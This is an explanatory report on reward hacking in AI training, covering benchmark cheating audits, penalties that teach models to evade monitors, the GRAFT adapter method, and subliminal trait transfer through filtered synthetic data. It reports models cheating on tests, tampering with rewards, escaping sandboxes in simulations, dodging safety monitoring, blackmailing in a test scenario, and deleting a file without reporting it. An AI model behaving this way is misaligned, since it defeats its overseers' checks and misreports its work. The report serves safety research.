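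Public collections have similar weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and succeeded on 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's 10%, because the auditors asked the models to cheat and Anthropic's figure includes other kinds of faults. The auditors also found several exploits for the same task, so fixing one may leave others open.

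Anthropic's new checks didn't catch everything. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

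### Training on 80 environments that reward cheating

To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its real environments, all of which allowed cheating. Monitors had caught models cheating in some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that models could cheat in the others.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations based partly on the summer's security incidents, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, give dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The model from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the same security simulations.

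The setup resembles ordinary training in that the environments are real and nobody added weaknesses for the model to exploit. But Anthropic selected all 80 because they were hackable, whereas a production run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones and includes training meant to encourage good behaviour. The experiment shows what training on only hackable environments can do, but not how much cheating a normal run can contain before the same behaviour appears. Another language model also simulated the results of every action, so the model never attacked a real system.

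A comparison with the same model trained on 80 sound environments would have made the result clearer, because any further reinforcement learning might make a model more determined to finish its tasks. The public models partly serve as that comparison, since they had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but they differ from the experimental model in many other ways.

Anthropic suspects that its spring clean-up prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to the ones that happened. It notes that cheating in training isn't the only cause of such behaviour. It also reports evidence that environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking.

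*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), as evidence that reward hacking could lead to deception and sabotage of research.

Experiments with supervised fine-tuning also suggest that models can learn to cheat in ways their training examples didn't show. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless cheating went on to cheat in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. According to *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a student model can learn exploits by imitating a teacher's examples, but in several cases the behavior lasted longer when the model had learned it through reinforcement learning.

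Learning how to cheat doesn't always make a model cheat unasked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested two models fine-tuned on exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of a set of new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B in under 5%.

The wording of the training prompt can also affect what a model learns. In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt explicitly asks for the cheat, and the developer removes that request afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model trained on solutions that cheat on test cases, with prompts requesting the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat when nobody asked. A plausible explanation is that it learned to follow an unusual instruction, whereas a model that sees the same solutions under ordinary prompts learns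 that cheating is how to solve a coding task.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

A model rewarded in training for finding leaked answers might keep looking for them on tasks where nothing has leaked. Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) believes this has happened to most leading coding models.

Gui gave eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The models could read the code and propose a solution but not change anything. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so the models couldn't look up the official fix. Each model attempted each task three times.

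Nearly all the models looked for the fix anyway. Some searched the project's history for later changes, others searched its stored records for deleted changes, and others searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched one place after another, found nothing, and went back to the task.

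Two MiniMax models each showed such behaviour on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 showed it on one of the ten, a task about a build failure, where Gui accepts that inspecting the installed software was probably ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious on any of the 20 tasks, apart from a similar inspection on the build-failure task.

Harder tasks tended to attract more attempts, and two of the simplest attracted none. One of those was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice. But Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between tries at the same task, and a task that models always fail has no variation. The measure therefore picks out tasks that models sometimes solve, which aren't necessarily the hardest.

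It's also debatable how much of this was cheating. A programmer asked to fix a bug would often check whether somebody had already fixed it, and the instructions that Gui describes don't forbid this. Some of the searches rated most serious, such as listing installed libraries, can be part of normal work.

### Did training environments teach this?

Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible because a coding environment can contain the later fix unless its developers remove it, as Reflection did for Beam. Anthropic's experiment also shows that rewarding models for cheating can change how they behave elsewhere. Because all the models used the same tools and instructions, the differences between them must come from the models themselves.

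But a difference between models could come from any stage of their training. The models may have learned from human-written text that people look for existing fixes, or reinforcement learning on sound tasks may have made them more persistent. Some developers may also have trained their models not to cheat. Gui didn't compare versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, or train one model on leaking environments and another on sealed ones.

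The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its security tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, cheating didn't correlate with a model's ability, and the institute thinks it comes from how developers train and align each model. This supports Gui's general view that training matters, but doesn't identify leaking environments as the cause.

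Whether a model cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

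Nobody retrained the agents between these conditions, so the difference must come from what they had just seen. Their earlier training may still explain why they were so ready to copy a cheat. A model's rate of cheating therefore depends on both its training and its situation, and Gui's results can't show how much each contributes.

### When the answer is in the next folder

Gui's models searched for answers that weren't there, whereas *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) made the answers easy to find. It added an "admin" folder with the reference solution and hidden tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Software recorded any access to these files, so determining whether an agent had looked didn't require a judge.

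Five agents attempted every task under five levels of instruction. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 44.9% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 25.0% | 11.8% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using a possible information leak | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
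| Don't access solutions or tests | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, and a specific one cut it to nearly zero. Developers can rarely give a specific warning, because the worst leaks are the ones nobody has noticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files more often with either of the two vaguer warnings than with no warning. On one task, it considered whether copying the solution would count as an exploit and concluded that it was valid problem-solving.

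The rates without a warning may overstate deliberate cheating, because a notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A user might find that acceptable, but during training the attempt would earn full reward for a solution matched to the answer.

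The rates may be too low in another respect. The software records only access to the planted files, so an agent that cheated in some other way would count as honest.

These results also cast doubt on Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched when there was nothing to find, but Claude Opus 5, a later model, opened the answers in almost a third of its attempts when they were close at hand. The timing also differed. Gui found that models usually began searching after an honest attempt had stalled. In a sample of 160 attempts with the general warning, Roth and colleagues found that half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the work, perhaps because an agent exploring its folders soon came across the files.

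How often a model cheats depends heavily on the kind of cheating available. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models two other tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted answers and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a single score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different setting.

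### The newest models in Gray Swan's test

Cawley (2026) reported on 6 December, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models for reward hacking. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

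| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

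The test covers more than coding. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

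"Far less likely" is a comparison with other companies' models, not with earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Older models from both companies cheated in AISI's security tests. AISI counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's tasks were very different from Gray Swan's, so the drop to 0.8% or 4.1% doesn't measure progress.

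An average can also hide a problem in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Tests given before release can also miss serious faults. In its September analysis of the security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its own audits hadn't shown that the models could behave so badly. It has since added tests for this, including a security task with no permitted solution.

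Still, the gap between under 5% and over 50% is far too large to be noise, so high rates of cheating aren't inevitable in a capable model. Gray Swan's results don't show how OpenAI and Anthropic achieved the lower rates.

### How a penalty can teach a model to cheat unnoticed

One remedy is to monitor training and penalise any attempt that looks like cheating, as Reflection's judge did for Beam's coding tasks. This works well for the cheats that the monitor detects, but any that it consistently misses become the best way to earn reward.

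Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the colour of a banana. The correct answer earns 1 point. The reward function has a flaw, so adding an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed" earns another 0.1. The monitor recognises "actually" but not "indeed". Suppose that it reduces the reward for any flagged answer to 0. The GRPO formula then gives these training signals:

| Answer | No penalty | "Actually" penalised | After "actually" has disappeared |
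|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | −1.41 | +0.60 | −1.00 |
| "A banana is actually yellow." | +0.71 | −1.41 | |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | +0.71 | +0.81 | +1.00 |

The penalty helps the honest answer at first, but "indeed" still gets the strongest signal. Once "actually" has disappeared, only "indeed" and the honest answer remain, and training pushes the model away from the honest one. Discarding the flagged answers has the same weakness, because "indeed" still scores higher than the honest answer.

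The same thing happened with a larger model and a more realistic task. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model submitted its solution with a copy of the tests, so it could cheat by tampering with either. The monitor caught every case of one kind of tampering and none of the others.

With no penalty, the model cheated on most attempts by tampering in a way the monitor could detect. With the penalty, it stopped this tampering completely but cheated on about 26% of attempts in another way, which the monitor did not detect. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

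Anthropic seems to have had this danger in mind in August, when it modified the monitor for its higher-risk training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### GRAFT: learning the cheat in parts that can be removed

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. They keep the model's original parameters fixed and add two small sets of new ones, called *adapters*. One adapter is for behaviour the developer wants to keep, and the other is for behaviour to discard.

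The model trains with both adapters switched on. An attempt that the monitor flags as cheating changes only the discard adapter, and with double strength. Any other attempt changes both. The model also practises separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, using only the keep adapter, so that it still works well without the other one. If $U$ stands for the updates from unflagged attempts, $F$ for those from flagged ones and $A$ for those from the separate tasks, then

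$$\text{keep} \leftarrow U + A, \qquad \text{discard} \leftarrow U + 2F.$$

After training, the developer deletes the discard adapter. A flagged attempt keeps its full reward, so training gives the model no incentive to hide its cheating from the monitor.

On the number puzzle, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After Ward and colleagues deleted the discard adapter, the model hardly cheated at all, even in ways that the monitor couldn't detect. On a version of the puzzle that didn't allow cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, roughly matching the best of the other methods. When every attempt changed both adapters, deleting one still left the model cheating on about 22% of attempts, so directing the updates was essential. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating without eliminating it, but it matched GRAFT when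 only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

It is less obvious why GRAFT should prevent cheating that the monitor never flags, since those attempts change both adapters. On the number puzzle, the model could earn its reward through the detectable cheat, so training put little pressure on it to find another. In other cases, the discard adapter may already make all kinds of cheating likely, which would leave less for the keep adapter to learn. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for this second explanation.

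They also tested a version for supervised fine-tuning, which applies directly to filtered training data. Qwen3-32B learned from recorded attempts at command-line tasks, half of which involved cheating. The simulated monitor detected only a fifth of the cheating attempts. The table shows how three versions of the model behaved on 99 new tasks when the prompt told them to cheat.

| Training | Tasks with cheating |
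|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Only honest attempts, chosen by a perfect filter | about 30% |
| GRAFT, with a fifth of the cheating labelled | 0% |

The perfect filter kept cheating out of the training data, but the model still cheated on request as often as before. Training with GRAFT removed that behavior, and the model solved just as many tasks honestly. Removing it isn't always an advantage, because a model that refuses to look for loopholes when a user asks for them is failing to follow instructions. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, too few to show whether GRAFT was better. Ward and colleagues trained each version only once.

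GRAFT can also remove useful skills when the discard adapter is deleted, because honest attempts change that adapter too. If the model starts to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest ones left to learn from. In six experiments with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method tested, but the model often did worse on the intended task than when it was trained with a penalty. Without the practice that used only the keep adapter, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six experiments.

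Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often that happens in real training. The reinforcement-learning experiments involved single answers, not long agent tasks, and the monitors were simple rules with known blind spots. GRAFT has not been tested with a language model as the monitor.

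## Subliminal learning and model collapse: what filtered data still carries and what it loses

Most of the checks described so far accept or reject one item at a time, so they can miss some faults that appear only across the whole set. If a model writes 10,000 children's stories and nine in ten are about a girl called Lily, a judge that reads one story will find nothing wrong with it. Other faults come from the model that wrote the data, and careful reading may never reveal them.

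### A trait passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the clearest example. The researchers prompted or fine-tuned a base model to have some trait, such as a love of owls. This *teacher* then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed every reply that contained anything but numbers in the required format. A *student*, another copy of the base model, learned to imitate the remaining replies without seeing the owl prompt.

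The student picked up the teacher's preference for owls. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students mentioned owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%. Other animals and trees gave similar results, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning for maths problems.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Students picked it up from number lists even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They also picked it up from maths reasoning that had been filtered to keep correct answers and remove harmful content. Model classifiers couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits, and people who read many examples found no sign of them.

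The effect depended on the base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A model with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this can happen. Both parameters start at 0. The model's output on number tasks is $w_1 + w_2$, and its preference for owls is $w_1$. A developer makes the teacher by raising $w_1$ to 1, which raises both outputs to 1.

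The student trains only on the number task. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally until each reaches 0.5 and the number output is 1. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although no example had anything to do with owls. In a model from another family, the liking for owls might be $w_1 - w_2$, and the same training would leave it at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. In a simplified version, let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

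$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. But real fine-tuning takes many steps and usually uses sampled text instead of the teacher's full outputs, so only experiments can show how strong the effect is.

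### When the effect appears

Early attempts to repeat the result with open models were inconsistent. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter, and vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 13.0% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model.

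*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. With about 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model chose cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples.

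They suggest that the student can fit the numbers either by memorising them or by making one simple change, becoming more like a model with a preference for cats. Memorising gets harder with every new example, and a small adapter has little capacity for it. The 87% is close to a worst case, because they reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. Still, small adapters and large datasets are both common.

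*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies the simple change as a *steering vector*, a single direction that shifts a model's internal activity towards some behaviour. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) put such a vector into the teacher instead of using a prompt. Steering worked on all four of their models, while prompting had worked clearly on only one.

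In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. In one experiment, the model played chess against an engine it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. They steered a teacher to hack in every game and had it write number sequences.

| Student trained on numbers from | Games with attempted hacking |
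|---|---|
| No teacher (original model) | 10.9% |
| An unsteered or randomly steered teacher | at most 7.3% |
| The hacking teacher | 58.3% |

This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text. But text alone was enough to pass on a skill. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

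Removing a few suspicious items is unlikely to stop this kind of transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. The signal seems to be a slight bias across the whole dataset, too weak to notice in any one list of numbers.

### Traits that cross between model families

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families, but traits can also spread by other routes. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained students on about 20,000 ordinary answers from teachers in different families.

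Gemma 4 resorts to blackmail nearly every time in a test scenario designed to tempt it. Training a Nemotron model on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate in that scenario from 4.7% to 25.8% of runs. Conmy suspected that the 844 role-play prompts in the training data caused the increase. Deleting them did not lower the rate, which was 26.2%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's cut it to 8.7%.

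In another experiment, a Llama model was trained on 20,000 items from a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about topics censored in China. A filter found only four items related to China. After training on the rest, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China, with answers from a more honest model, reduced the rate to about 5%.

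Conmy doesn't know why the traits spread. The data may contain traces of meaning that the filter missed. For example, a filter meant to hide a teacher's fondness for Britain might remove every mention of the country but leave references to rain and fish and chips. In both experiments, the student improved when it was shown a better answer to the relevant kind of question, whereas deletion left it with no example of how to respond to such questions.

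### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

A dataset can also carry over the instructions that produced it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. The model did this 28% of the time.

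They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and checked the resulting set partly by hand. No cheating remained. Training the model on these solutions with the original prompt made it cheat less, but training it without the line that encouraged cheating made it cheat more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the solutions. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning mentions the error and discusses adding a condition to get around it, but the model then writes the correct function. The final answer is correct, but the student also learns to reason about getting around tests unprompted. About half of the reasoning records mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them.

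Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. The data made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini cheat less, but both had started with high rates of cheating, and they still cheated more than they did after training with the encouragement left in the prompt. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

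Inoculation prompting, described in the previous section, changes the prompt in the opposite direction. Azarbal's later work uses a similar method in reinforcement learning. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a more permissive prompt.

In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

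### How rare things disappear

Filtered data can also lose some of what the original data contained. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. They found that training indiscriminately on such data causes lasting defects and that the rare parts of the original data disappear. They called this *model collapse*, which became the best-known argument against model-written data.

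The loss can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose a collection has 100 recipes, 98 with wheat flour and 2 with buckwheat. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new recipes, on which the next model trains. The new set will contain two buckwheat recipes on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

If that happens, the next model has no examples of buckwheat in its training data and can't produce it again. The chance that buckwheat has disappeared rises to about 28% after two generations, 53% after five and 70% after ten.

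A larger collection would make such accidents much rarer, but a filter can remove buckwheat from a collection of any size. Suppose a judge accepts every good wheat recipe but only half of the good buckwheat ones, because they look unusual. The odds that a recipe uses buckwheat then halve with each generation. After five generations, a set of 100,000 recipes would contain about 64 with buckwheat instead of 2,000. Every recipe might be excellent, so checking them individually would not reveal the loss. Llama 3's judges similarly removed mostly answers to hard prompts.

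### Verification as a remedy

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argued that developers should select from model-written data instead of avoiding it. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems. Its top 50 candidates included an answer this accurate on 60.4% of problems, but the model couldn't reliably identify it.

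A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers did worse than the first model. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, the new model's accuracy was nearly double the first model's.

They also worked out how good a verifier needs to be for questions with two possible answers. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers before filtering, and $a$ and $b$ are the chances that the verifier accepts a right and a wrong answer, then a model with unlimited data learns the truth if

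$$e < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Above that limit, it learns the exact opposite. This condition is the same as requiring a purity above 50%.

The limit is less strict when answers can be wrong in many ways. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model beat the old one even with a verifier that accepted every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. By the purity formula, only about a third of the new model's training data was right. Many of the wrong answers were probably close to the right ones, or wrong in different directions.

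A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, then trained new models on selected summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select the training data worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama 2 worked better, perhaps because it selected examples that were easy to learn from. The best verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, and training on the eighth it scored highest worked better than training on all the human summaries. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, so it could hardly replace human data.

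### Where repeated filtering leads

Those experiments filtered the data once. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens when a model writes data, a verifier filters it, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats. They used linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a set of unknown numbers, $\theta^*$. The verifier has its own belief about them, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point $(x, y)$ if

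$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c.$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Because the verifier rejects data far from its own estimate, $\theta_c$, each round pulls the model towards that estimate. If the amount of data grows without limit from round to round, the model converges to $\theta_c$ whatever the true value is, and a stricter verifier only makes it converge faster.

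Suppose a model is estimating the average height in some population. The truth is 170 cm, the verifier's belief is 172 cm, and the model starts at 160 cm. If each round removes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's belief, the estimates are as follows:

| Round | Estimate (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 167.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 170.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 171.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 171.9 | 1.9 |

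A developer who stopped after eight rounds would think the verifier was excellent. By round 20, the model has picked up nearly all of the verifier's error, though it is still far more accurate than at the start. A model that started at 169 cm would end up less accurate than it began. With an unbiased verifier, the model would approach the true value.

Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in an image model that learned to draw digits from only 500 real examples. After 40 rounds of filtering, it scored 21.17 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images got much worse. But the best verifier had been trained on the 60,000 images, so filtering passed on information from those images. With weaker verifiers, quality leveled off early or declined.

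The theory assumes one fixed target and a verifier that never changes, whereas writing has no single right answer and developers can replace a judge between rounds. The theory still gives good reason to be suspicious when a model keeps improving according to the same judge that selects its data.

### Mixing in real data

Real data changes the result because it keeps bringing back what the models have lost. Return to the judge that accepts only half of the buckwheat recipes, and suppose that half of every new training set is fresh human writing, with buckwheat in 2% of recipes. The share of buckwheat, $s$, now settles where

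$$s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \approx 1.3\%.$$

Buckwheat is still rarer than it should be, but it no longer disappears.

Yi and colleagues' review of earlier work describes two remedies. Mixing in enough fresh real data makes repeated training more stable. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds, instead of replacing it, can keep errors within bounds. Neither remedy makes synthetic data harmless, and one study they cite found that even a small proportion of it can hurt performance.

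Most of the pipelines in the earlier sections start from real code, documents or tool calls, so they are some way from the worst case that Shumailov and colleagues described. Starting from real material protects variety only if the filter keeps the unusual examples.

### What developers can check beyond single items

The easiest safeguard is a *provenance record*, which lists the model that wrote each item, its base model, the full prompt and the filters the item passed. Azarbal and colleagues' 146 solutions would look harmless to someone who saw only the code, but the record would show that the prompt encouraged cheating. If a developer later discovers that a teacher was a reward hacker, the record also shows which data to replace. The record can't show whether a trait has passed to the student.

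Choosing a teacher from a different family than the student removes most of the risk of subliminal learning, and a judge from a third family is less likely to favour either of them. But in Conmy's results, blackmail and false claims about China both transferred between families. Having several families answer the same kinds of prompts may help more than switching from one teacher to another, because it gives the student other examples of how to behave.

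Tests of the whole dataset can catch some of the remaining problems. To preserve variety, a developer can count topics, styles and levels of difficulty before and after filtering, and set quotas where the filter has removed too much. Yi and colleagues used quotas on a small scale by keeping the best tenth of the images of each digit, so that the digits easiest to draw wouldn't dominate the dataset.

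To detect hidden traits, Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model and trained a single steering vector on the suspect data. The vector closely matched the one they had put in the teacher, and when they added it to the model's activations on neutral prompts, the model's replies showed the bias. Because they had planted the bias as a vector, the method may work less well on traits that arise by accident.

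A more direct test is to train a trial student on the data and compare it with a student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same prompts. Dubiński and colleagues used this control for letter counting. The trial should use the same base model, training method and amount of data as the real run, because Feng, Springer and colleagues found that all three affect how much of a trait transfers. It should also test the student in situations where a bad trait would matter, since a student that has learned to hack a chess game may still answer normally when asked about its favourite animal.
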